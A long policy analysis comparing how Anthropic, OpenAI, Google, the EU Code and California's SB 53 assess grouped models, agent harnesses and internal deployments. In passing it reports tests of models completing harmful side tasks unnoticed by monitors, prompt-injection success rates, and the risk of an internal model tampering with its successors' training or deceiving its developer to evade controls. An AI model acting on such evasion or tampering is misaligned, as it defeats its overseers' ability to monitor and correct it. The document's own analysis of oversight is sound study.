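The Code's phrase "a more capable model" is also loose. Suppose the imaginary company owes an update on A and is three weeks from releasing a successor to R that scores 88 in general capability and 60 in cyber. The successor is more capable than A in general, so the company might skip the update, even though the new model's report would contain nothing about A's much higher cyber ability. The exception should require the successor to be more capable in the risk areas for which the old model needs an update.

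### How Anthropic and OpenAI group models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the company group similar models in a Risk Report, "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". A footnote to its industry-wide recommendations adds that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer wouldn't need a new one for each release.

Anthropic doesn't define "similar" or require lower scores on particular tests. It could group C and S with R for the reasons the Code gives, but it could also group models because they have the same architecture or customers. But Anthropic's justification is supposed to appear in a published report, while a developer's justification under the Code may go only to the AI Office. The best rule would use the Code's conditions and require developers to publish their justification.

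Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* on Claude Opus 4 had already taken a stricter approach. It set conditions that a later model would have to meet for the same analysis to cover it. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not, although both came from cheaper lines. Setting the conditions in advance makes it harder for a developer to expand a group later just because including a new model would be convenient.

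Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 centred on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave separate alignment assessments to a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and to Claude Gov, a government version of Sonnet 4.5. Separate assessments were sensible because a version that refuses less can be riskier than its sibling without being more capable.

Grouping also means that a weakness in the original analysis affects the safety case for every model in the group. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report's claims about automated research applied to Opus 4.6 and any less capable model, but not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR also concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this risk, partly because it relied on a survey about model use that had a small sample and imprecise questions.

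Two models in the August 2026 report were hard to cover with either analysis. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's description of an internal "Model 2" as better than Claude Mythos 5 in some areas, worse in others and slightly more capable overall. Under the Code's approach, a developer would have to choose the reference separately for each risk.

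OpenAI's footnote exempts distilled, fine-tuned and quantized models from additional safety measures only if the original model was below High. This exemption is less useful now than it was in April 2025, because it doesn't cover models distilled from GPT-6 Astra, Sol or Luna, which OpenAI rated at least High for cyberattacks in September 2026.

In its framework, OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards for models at that level, so most deployments should need few new ones and little new stress-testing. Reuse is reasonable for a filter outside the model that checks every answer, but riskier for trained refusals, which may work less well in a small model than in a large one.

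### Whether smaller siblings stay below larger ones

Anthropic's releases in September and October 2026 come close to the example Campos imagined. Anthropic (2026) published summaries of Opus 5.5, the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and the small Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub. It treats all three as able to help someone with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. None reaches Anthropic's higher thresholds for new weapons or for automating research.

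| Measure | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index, combining many tests | 169.12 | 167.93 | Well below Opus 5.5 |
| Automated tests on known weapons | The comparison for Sonnet 5.5 | Close to Opus 5.5; equal to or above Sonnet 5 | About equal to or above Sonnet 5; below Opus 5 |
| Estimated ability to help with new weapons | Highest of the three | Similar to or below Opus 5 | Above Sonnet 5; below Opus 5 |
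| Harmful coding requests refused | 81.0% | 85.2% | 84.3% |

On most of these measures, the more expensive models are more capable, but the size of the gap varies. Sonnet 5.5 is only 1.19 points behind Opus 5.5 on the index and close to it on known weapons, but well behind on new ones. Anthropic also tested whether the models could carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When the monitor couldn't read the model's reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time on one test and Haiku 5.5 only 6%. Haiku often declined to try, which explains part of that gap.

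Anthropic used the larger models' results to save work on the smaller ones. It found that Opus 5.5 was below the higher thresholds and applied that finding to Sonnet 5.5, which was less capable on most tests. It ran only automated biology tests on Haiku 5.5, without the human experts and participants it uses for frontier models.

In those automated tests, Haiku 5.5 unexpectedly beat both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a model from another advanced line, at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic played down the result because Haiku struggled to design new sequences from its predictions and did poorly on long, open-ended research. To use Opus 5 as the reference for Haiku 5.5 under the EU rule, Anthropic would have to treat the RNA result as a minor gain that doesn't materially raise the risk. The evidence on sequence design supports that conclusion, though reaching it still requires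 judgement.

The choice of reference for Sonnet 5.5 is harder. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Opus 5. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that has both good and harmful uses. Compared with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 has similar or lower scores but weaker safeguards. Opus 5 is the more natural reference for new weapons, because it has the same safeguards as Sonnet 5.5 and Anthropic estimates that its ability is similar or greater.

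A less capable model can also be easier to misuse. Anthropic measured how often attackers could take over a model by hiding instructions in material it was reading, such as emails and web pages. Given 15 attempts, they succeeded 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. Haiku 5.5 is much better than its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, against which they succeeded 83.2% of the time, but a developer that looked only at dangerous abilities would miss the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. This gap matters most when the small model works as an agent with access to someone's accounts.

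In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was far less capable at cyberattacks than its sibling GPT-6 Astra. But Sol's successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, soon reached the Critical rating, which no OpenAI model on sale had received in July.

Cheaper models are therefore mostly less capable than the flagship of their own generation, but they can match or exceed more expensive models from the previous one. Haiku 5.5 equalled or beat Sonnet 5 on known weapons, and GPT-6.2 Sol has a higher cyber rating than any of the GPT-5.6 models. A developer that uses one assessment for several siblings should normally choose a reference model from the same generation. An older reference can still work for a weak enough model, as when OpenAI compared GPT-6 Luna's biology scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the developer still needs to test the new model in every risk area where it relies on the comparison.

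## Agents, tools and running-time settings

The comparisons so far gave each model a single score in each domain, but a model's score also depends on the tools it can use, the software around it and how long it may work on a task. Changing any of these can make a product more dangerous without changing the weights, and a rule written for "models" may not require a new assessment after such a change.

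### How the same weights can do more

On its own, a model takes in text or images and produces text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by running it in a loop with software called a *harness*. The harness gives the model a task, carries out the action it chooses, such as running a command or opening a web page, and returns the result so that the model can choose the next action. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the harness also determines which tools the model can use, what information is kept between requests and how the model's working context is managed.

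Tools help make up for knowledge and abilities a model lacks. A model with a search engine can find a paper it never saw in training, and a model with a terminal can run its code, read the error message and try again. Longer reasoning gives a model time to drop a bad approach, although the gains typically level off. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows this by plotting the same model at several reasoning settings.

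Making several attempts in parallel raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1, twelve attempts give about a 72% chance. But someone has to recognise which attempt worked, which is usually easy in hacking, where a successful attack gets into the target, and hard in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. Extra attempts should therefore add more to cyber risk than to biological risk.

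A developer can also put many agents on one job, with some doing parts of the work and others checking it. None of this running-time compute counts towards the legal thresholds.

### Measured differences

The test ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Other models show gaps at least as large:

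| Model | Standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95% |

With the standard harness, a model carries forward the notes it selects. The adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the 99.9% run cost $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost $26,000, so higher spending doesn't explain the better result.

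Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, got the Opus 5 result by running Anthropic's model in that harness and completing every level. Anyone with access to a model can try the same thing, so its developer doesn't fully control how capable it becomes.

OpenAI and ARC Prize have disagreed about the right set-up for testing models on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to retaining that reasoning and condensing old context. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with its set-up, while ARC Prize defended a common set-up as the fair way to compare developers.

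A common harness is better for ranking companies, but a safety assessment needs to measure what a model can do when someone has set it up well. The choice of harness also affects which model counts as "most capable". Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, but Astra reaches 100% in its own adapted harness.

Tests of dangerous abilities show the same effect as the puzzles. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, uses a computer by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's tests of whether Operator could acquire money and computing power and run AI models by itself. OpenAI ran each task ten times, then repeated the tests with more detailed prompts written to work around the model's weaknesses.

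| Task | Ordinary prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Load packaged software and launch a server | 0% | 90% |
| Set up a service that resells access to OpenAI's models, with the key supplied | 20% | 80% |
| Rent a cloud computer with an AI chip | 60% | 80% |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | 10% | 30% |
| Set up the resale service in full, with payment in cryptocurrency | 0% | 0% |

The weights were the same in both columns. With better instructions, the model went from always failing one step to almost always completing it, but it did no better on the full task, which requires many steps in a row to succeed.

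The wrong tools can also hide a model's ability. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet 86% of the time, far more often than Operator, although OpenAI had built Operator on a GPT-4o base model. Operator tended to read long strings of characters off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, which led to mistakes. The two models had different training, so the comparison isn't exact, but OpenAI attributed many of Operator's failures to its reliance on screenshots and a cursor.

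Test results also depend on whether the model gets help from a person who knows part of the attack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports tests of three models on two simulated computer networks. None could complete either attack unaided or with a rough plan, but all three completed both with high accuracy when OpenAI supplied partial code for the solution. A finding that a model can't carry out an attack may therefore apply only to attackers who can't write that code themselves.

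### What the rules cover

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, using the highest-capability settings and the best harnesses currently available. The tests are meant to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they aren't limited to the weaker settings of an ordinary product.

Some of OpenAI's thresholds describe a model combined with tools or equipment. One version of its Critical cyber threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. One version of its Critical biology threshold refers to a model that someone could connect to equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish. A developer can't rule out either capability just by questioning a model in a chat window.

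OpenAI's framework also lets the company count a product's design as a safeguard. OpenAI can argue that a misaligned model is safe because the system gives it no way to take harmful actions or to run long enough to cause harm. That is a fair argument about a particular product, but it no longer holds when the company adds a tool the model lacked.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to providers of models and "not AI systems", yet it requires providers to consider the system architecture, other software and running-time compute that they can reasonably foresee. Its glossary mostly resolves this apparent contradiction by treating versions "with access to different tools" as versions of the same model. A chat product and an agent with identical weights can therefore both fall under the testing and reporting duties for that model.

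The Code also requires developers' tests to at least match what attackers could get the model to do, and to give the model the tools it will have in expected use. Expected use includes products that the developer is only considering, as well as products that others have built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use. If a company launches a chat model in autumn and plans to give it a terminal the following spring, it should test the model with a terminal before the launch. Developers must also monitor the model inside their own products after release.

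A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has no duties under the Code's chapter unless it also counts as the provider of a model, and writing a harness wouldn't normally make it one. The model's provider has to foresee what such companies will build. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, the coding agent Devin began using that model in its own harness on launch day.

Google also tries to test the "systems that will likely be produced with the model". It expects acceleration of AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Its threshold for this risk depends on whether a model "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, and Google may judge that partly from its own research progress. Assessing one model at a time could miss acceleration that comes from several models working together.

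Google also argues that if the surrounding workflow matters this much, a thief who steals only the weights gains less, and it counts this as a reason against requiring the most expensive protection. The argument is weaker if outsiders can build a good harness quickly, as Strands Agents did for Opus 5. But that harness was for solving puzzles, and one for a research laboratory is much harder to set up, so the example doesn't show whether outsiders could build that quickly too.

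### How OpenAI assessed its agent products

OpenAI hasn't followed one practice for agents:

| Release | Report | Threshold decision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on GPT-4o, January 2025 | Own system card | Two ratings carried over, two retested |
| Operator on o3, May 2025 | Addendum to the o3 card | All ratings carried over |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Own system card | New decision: High in biology |
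| GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT, Codex and ChatGPT Work, August 2026 | Cards for the model versions | Ratings attached to the model versions |

For Operator, OpenAI kept GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cyberattacks. It retested for weapons and autonomy because it thought computer use could plausibly affect those two risks. Operator succeeded on only 1% of the biology tasks and stayed at Low. But in one task it reached the right page of a genetic database in all ten attempts and never reported the sequence correctly, because it misread or miscounted the letters. A tool that downloads the file could eliminate that failure, so the Low rating partly reflected the limits of the interface.

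Operator also needed its own system card because it posed risks that GPT-4o didn't have as a chat model. OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 ordinary tasks, such as shopping and managing email. It made 13 errors, five of which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, such as sending an email to the wrong person. Making the agent ask for confirmation before important actions cut this risk by about 90%.

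Four months later, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with a version of o3 but kept GPT-4o in the version for outside developers, so two models were in use under one product name. The o3 version had little additional training and no built-in terminal or coding environment, and OpenAI carried over o3's ratings, which were below High for all three risks. Carrying ratings over is reasonable in a case like this, provided that the original tests gave the model at least the tools that the product has.

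ChatGPT agent combined Operator's browser with deep research, an earlier tool for long online investigations, and added a terminal and access to users' files. It used a new model in the o3 family. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to the model as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company's earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and it worried that a series of small gains could take a model past it without any single step looking important.

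Results from SecureBio, an outside evaluator, fit this decision. The agent performed about as well as o3 on tasks that required little searching. On ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding and combining publications, it answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. In cyber and AI self-improvement, OpenAI found little difference from earlier models and left the ratings below High. The evidence doesn't show how much of the biology gain came from the tools and how much from the new training.

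In its cyber tests, OpenAI focused on results without web browsing, because the model might otherwise have looked up published solutions to the exercises. This made the scores a better measure of hacking skill, but the set-up was weaker than the product customers received, which could always browse. Testing with browsing on unpublished exercises would have matched the product more closely without letting the model look up solutions.

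The product also seems to have changed during SecureBio's assessment. It stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began to answer after a single reasoning step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on questions about pathogens and molecular biology then fell below o3's. SecureBio used only ten questions from each of the two tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But an evaluator who tested only the changed product could have judged the agent less capable than its predecessor.

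OpenAI said it was treating "this launch" of ChatGPT agent as High, and Fortune (2025) called the agent the first "product" with that classification. A month later, OpenAI also treated a model, gpt-5-thinking, as High. If the rating belongs to a launch, the company has to decide again when it uses the same weights in another product, whereas a rating for the model should apply to every product that uses it.

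By 2026, OpenAI was mostly rating models and then using them across its products. In the August update to GPT-5.6, however, ChatGPT received new versions of Sol and Luna, while the agent products Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July ones. OpenAI distinguished the versions by month and treated the August ones as High in both cyber and biology. "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore had different weights in ChatGPT and Codex, and customers needed the system card for the right month.

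In November, OpenAI launched the GPT-6.2 models at the same time in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its service for developers. The always-on "dots" were only a partial exception, because OpenAI ran extra tests on them but reported those tests in the card for GPT-6 Astra, the model they run on.

Rating the model makes sense when general-purpose models already come with agent training and OpenAI tests them at maximum settings. One strong assessment can then cover several products. But a model's card still needs a part on each agent product, because the risks from hidden instructions in web pages, access to a user's files and irreversible actions depend on what the product lets the model do. ChatGPT agent resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch and leak private data, while Operator on o3 resisted 75%, a difference that a test of biological knowledge would not have revealed.

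### Three ways to test coding agent A

The imaginary company sells coding agent A with a terminal and access to the customer's code. Suppose its cyber score of 74 comes from a test in that form, and that the company also tests the same weights in two other set-ups:

| Set-up | Cyber score | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bare weights, answering in text | 50 | Whatever A can do by running code and correcting its mistakes |
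| A as sold, with one attempt at each task | 74 | Better harnesses, repeated attempts and ways around refusals |
| A without refusals, with hacking tools, long reasoning and 12 attempts | 88 | Tools that appear later, and how well the product's safeguards work |

The company's threshold is 70, so testing the bare weights would lead it to release A without cyber safeguards. That test is still useful for checking whether a new round of training has changed the model, because a better harness can't raise the score.

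Judging A's safeguards requires testing A as sold. ChatGPT agent, for example, had monitors that checked users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers, and a test of the weights alone would miss all of them. But if A refuses a hacking task, a low score may reflect the refusal more than A's ability, which an attacker who gets past the refusal can still use.

The third set-up gives the best estimate of the danger, so the company should use it to decide whether A is above the threshold. But good harnesses take skilled people time to build, and a model may score highly only with expert help that few attackers have. To account for that help, the company can record how much each result needed, as OpenAI did when it separated unaided attempts from those with hints and partial code.

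The set-up also affects how the company judges reasoning model R. Suppose the company measured R's cyber score of 55 in a chat window, and R scores 71 in A's harness. The company had thought A's extra training explained why A was above the threshold and R was below it, but part of the difference came from the tools. It should compare the two models in the same harness before deciding that R doesn't need A's safeguards.

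### Upgrades with no change in weights

Suppose the company released R as a chat model and adds A's harness six months later. R's weights stay the same, but customers can now use it at a cyber score of 71. The rules treat this differently:

| Rule | Does the upgrade call for a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | Yes, if the new features make the old reports inapplicable and a threshold is within reach |
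| EU Code of Practice | Yes, if the change materially undermines the case for accepting R's risks |
| Google's framework | Not automatically, because the lighter check follows a post-training run |
| Training compute thresholds | No, because R's training compute hasn't changed |

The Code is the clearest on this point. European Commission guidance in the chapter lists additional tools and more running-time compute as possible grounds for updating a Model Report. As with extra post-training, the company must finish assessing its own upgrade before release. If an outsider builds a better harness for R, the company has a reasonable time after learning of the change to finish its assessment.

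Google monitors R after release and may run its threat-based tests more often if progress is fast enough to use up its safety margin. This leaves more to judgement than a rule requiring a new test for every major new tool.

Testing at maximum settings before release reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because many later upgrades, though not all, will add nothing the testers hadn't already tried. OpenAI commits to following improvements in these techniques and reassessing its tests "as needed", but sets no deadline.

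Companies often relax a product's limits after launch, too. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its memory switched off and tight limits on what its terminal could download, and said it might revisit both. Both restrictions protected against data theft, so lifting either should prompt at least a new test for that risk, even if the biology and cyber ratings stay the same.

The company should run its short cyber and biology tests on each new version. Whenever it adopts a substantially better harness, it should also run them on every model still on sale. For R, this would reveal the rise from 55 to 71 before customers received the upgrade. The company should repeat the tests at fixed intervals too, because outsiders can improve a harness without telling the company.

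## Internal models and restricted releases

Most of the duties described so far apply around the time of a release, but developers use models internally before selling them, and they never sell some models. According to Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company gave Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff first, as it had with its other frontier models. A rule that takes effect at release does not cover this earlier use.

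Internal use carries less risk of misuse by outsiders, but it gives a model more access to sensitive work. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and the safeguards on its products, sometimes without a human operator. A misaligned model in that position could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence the company uses to judge their safety.

### Anthropic's test for internal models

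Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every public model. Under Anthropic's current policy, they must also cover an internal model if the company determines that it meets both parts of a test:

1. The model could pose risks related to misalignment in high-stakes settings or to automated research.
2. Those risks significantly exceed the risks of models in an earlier Risk Report.

At a minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". The policy doesn't define the phrase. If a model plans and runs thousands of experiments but a person approves each batch, a company could argue that the research isn't fully autonomous. Whether the model still meets the general test depends on what the company considers significant.

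Chemical and biological weapons count towards Anthropic's trigger for public models but not towards this test. The omission is reasonable for misuse by employees, who are few and known to the company, but less so for theft, because a thief who copies an internal model's weights also gets its capabilities in biology.

Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model's misalignment or research risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start at the determination, not when staff begin using the model, so a company that took three months to decide could publish as late as four months after staff started using it. The next Risk Report must also discuss whether any decision since the last report to use such a model internally still seems reasonable. This review is valuable because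 the company will have seen how the model behaved by then.

### OpenAI's and Google's rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts a significant internal agent as a deployment if it substantially raises the capability frontier. The framework also requires safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, those that reach a Critical threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans".

OpenAI followed this approach with Astra. On 7 August 2026, when it had only preliminary evidence of Critical cyber ability, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to all work with the model and paused any work that didn't yet meet them, moving safety research to the new environments first. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The public release followed two days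 later.

OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework is much narrower. It covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal models only "in some cases", which it doesn't specify, for risks that come from circumventing oversight. If an employee told an internal model to probe a test network and the model attacked a real company by mistake, the framework may not cover the harm, because the model wouldn't have evaded anyone's oversight. OpenAI's broader voluntary framework might cover it, but the governance framework is the one OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law.

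Under Google's framework, the rules for an internal model depend on what employees do with it. Google defines a "high-risk internal deployment" as one that could enable a severe threat, for example when employees use a model to build internal security infrastructure or to automate AI research. Using the same model to summarise meetings presumably doesn't qualify. A governance body at Google must find the remaining risk acceptable before a high-risk deployment can begin.

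This requirement applies only to models that have reached certain thresholds, some of which concern automated AI research. A lower threshold concerns stealth and situational awareness, and a model reaches it when Google can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google then periodically assesses the misalignment risk and, if it considers the risk unacceptable, adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. For models that reach only the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, Google requires protection of the weights but no extra safeguards on internal use. It considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient against misuse by employees.

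Google commits to a full capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers this requirement. But the internal review depends on knowing that the model has reached a threshold, and Google assesses checkpoints during development only "as appropriate". A firm commitment to test each model before its first high-risk internal use would close this gap.

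### What counts as deployment in California

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to the text in AGORA, a developer "deploys" a model by letting a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes giving a third party the model for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it.

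| Who receives the model | Is it a deployment? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | No |
| An outside group that tests it for dangerous abilities | No |
| A contractor who helps to train it | No, if that is the main purpose |
| An early customer who uses it for ordinary work and sends feedback | Probably |
| Twenty vetted security firms that use it to find flaws in their software | Yes |
| The public | Yes |

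The exclusion lets developers get outside help before a model is ready, and they might use fewer independent testers without it. But it can cover a lot of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological safeguards didn't run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. If the contractors were mainly helping to develop or evaluate the models, their access wasn't a deployment under SB 53.

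The law doesn't ignore internal use, however. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company:

- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally";
- assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight;
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering.

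In the second of these, circumventing oversight is one example of what a wider duty covers. In OpenAI's governance framework, it is the only internal risk in scope, so the framework's text appears narrower than the statute.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they inform the office in writing. SB 53 doesn't set how often developers must carry out these assessments, so a company with a vague framework could have little to summarise.

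The public won't see these summaries, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised yearly report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require one on internal risk assessments.

Incident reporting covers internal frontier models as well as those on sale, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must report an incident in which a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This may well be the most important incident rule for internal models, because they often have more access to the developer's systems than customers' models do.

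### Internal models in the EU

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models when they place those models on the European market. A non-binding recital excludes a provider's own model if it is used for purely internal processes. This exclusion applies only if those processes aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and the use doesn't affect people's rights.

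It is unclear how this applies to an AI company. If an internal model writes most of the training data for a product the company sells, the company could call that work an internal process, while a regulator could call it essential to the product. The regulator's view seems stronger when the product couldn't exist without the data, but the recital doesn't address this case.

The European Commission's single-model approach covers some internal versions. If the imaginary company makes an internal agent from base model B, the agent belongs to the same model as C, R and A, which are already on the market. Internal model I has a new base, so it is a separate model. If the company intends to sell I in Europe, it must notify the Commission once it knows that the training will pass the compute threshold. If it never intends to sell I, it may have no European duties for it. Two companies with identical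 internal models could have different duties because of their sales plans.

### Releases to selected users

Developers offer some models only to selected users, an arrangement between internal use and general sale. A restricted release gives fewer people access, but those users often get a more capable model or weaker safeguards than the public does.

Google has an exception for "low-risk external deployments", which are small, private releases to particular groups, such as a few trusted testers. Google may skip the full capability assessment if its governance body would find the risk acceptable even if the model had already reached a threshold. For the higher thresholds, this judgment can include a safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the company has reduced the risk enough. This approach is sensible for a short trial with ten known testers, but it becomes harder to defend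 with each added tester, and Google doesn't set a maximum number.

OpenAI began to vary access by user in February 2026. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme based on identity and trust, launched with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors for suspicious activity can interrupt legitimate security work, because a request to find flaws in code may come from its owner or from an attacker. Trusted users face fewer of these interruptions. Security teams can also seek invitation-only access to "even more cyber capable or permissive models", though OpenAI's usage policies still apply. OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber in November, according to its *Safety* news page.

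A more capable model needs new tests of what it can do. A more permissive one may have the same abilities as the ordinary model, so the company mainly has to show that vetting and monitoring its users make up for the model refusing fewer requests. In either case, customers use the model for their own work, so SB 53 treats the release as a deployment and requires a report if the model is new or substantially modified.

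Anthropic has gone furthest in splitting its range this way. In April 2026, it gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release, with at least as much public documentation as a general one. The *System Card* (2026) called the model Anthropic's most capable frontier model to date. Anthropic also published a separate risk report on whether the model might take autonomous actions that contribute to serious harm. The report described Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, but acknowledged that it sometimes took concerning actions.

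In the next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable has filters that block a wider range of requests, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic sells Fable as a generally available product and offers Mythos only by invitation, through its Glasswing programme. Because they are one model deployed as two systems, a single set of capability tests can serve both, but each needs its own assessment of safeguards. Anthropic now covers both lines in a shared system card.

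| Release | Testing | Safeguards | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google model for a few trusted testers | Full assessment optional | Approval of the remaining risk | No SB 53 report if the main purpose is evaluation |
| OpenAI cyber model for vetted users | Required if a new threshold is plausibly within reach | Vetting, monitoring and usage policies | SB 53 report if new or substantially modified |
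| Mythos 5 | Capability tests shared with Fable 5 | Invitation only; narrower filters | SB 53 report; Anthropic's Risk Report |
| Fable 5 | Capability tests shared with Mythos 5 | Broader filters | SB 53 report; Anthropic's Risk Report |

The table assumes that each model passes California's compute threshold, which the companies don't confirm.

Anthropic's policy doesn't define "publicly deployed", so it is unclear whether a restricted release counts. This hardly matters for Mythos 5, because Fable 5 has the same weights and is generally available. But a restricted model with no public version might enter the next Risk Report automatically, or it might first have to meet the two-part test for internal models. Anthropic could settle this by counting any release to customers as public.

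### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second regular Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. The 30-day gap is the longest its policy allows, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considered it a long time at the current pace of AI. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

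| Model | Who could use it | Why it belongs in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public | The policy covers every public model |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Invited customers and Anthropic's staff | Customers have access, and staff use it heavily |
| Model 2 | Anthropic's staff only | Staff use it heavily, and it is better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks |
| Anthropic's other models on sale | The public | The policy covers every public model |

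Model 2 is the clearest example so far of a developer reporting on a model that it doesn't plan to sell. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said that Model 2 is one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi. He suggested other possible reasons for holding Model 2 back, such as specialisation for internal work, danger, or a worry that releasing it would speed up competitors.

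Anthropic may not have had to include Model 2, because it described the model as only slightly more capable than Mythos 5 overall and the policy's test requires significantly greater risk. But Model 2's 12.5-point lead in substituting for researchers is relevant to automated research, one of the two risks in the test. The policy also lets Anthropic add models voluntarily. Because Anthropic included Model 2, the public learned about a heavily used model that a release-based rule would have missed. Anthropic's other exploratory versions don't have to appear in a Risk Report unless they meet the test.

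In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the new rating in the later system card for Fable 5.1 and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those incidents.

Anthropic and OpenAI now seem to have internal models stronger than those they sell. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Some of her more than two dozen sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic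 replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic's reply is a good argument for covering internal models. The 30-day rule already requires an analysis if the company has determined that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any model it has publicly analysed. Otherwise, outsiders may have to wait for the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027.

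### The rules applied to internal model I

Internal model I scores highest of the imaginary company's models on every test, with 86 in biology, 88 in cyber and 82 in autonomy. Suppose staff let it write training code and run experiments overnight, and an engineer checks the results each morning. Later, the company, which has revenue above $500 million, considers offering Model I to 20 security firms, some of them in Europe.

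| Rule | While only staff use I | If 20 security firms use it too |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | In the Risk Report if the company finds significantly greater misalignment or research risk | Automatically in the Risk Report if the release counts as public |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Testing as a significant internal agent; safeguards during development if Critical | Testing, and safeguards before release |
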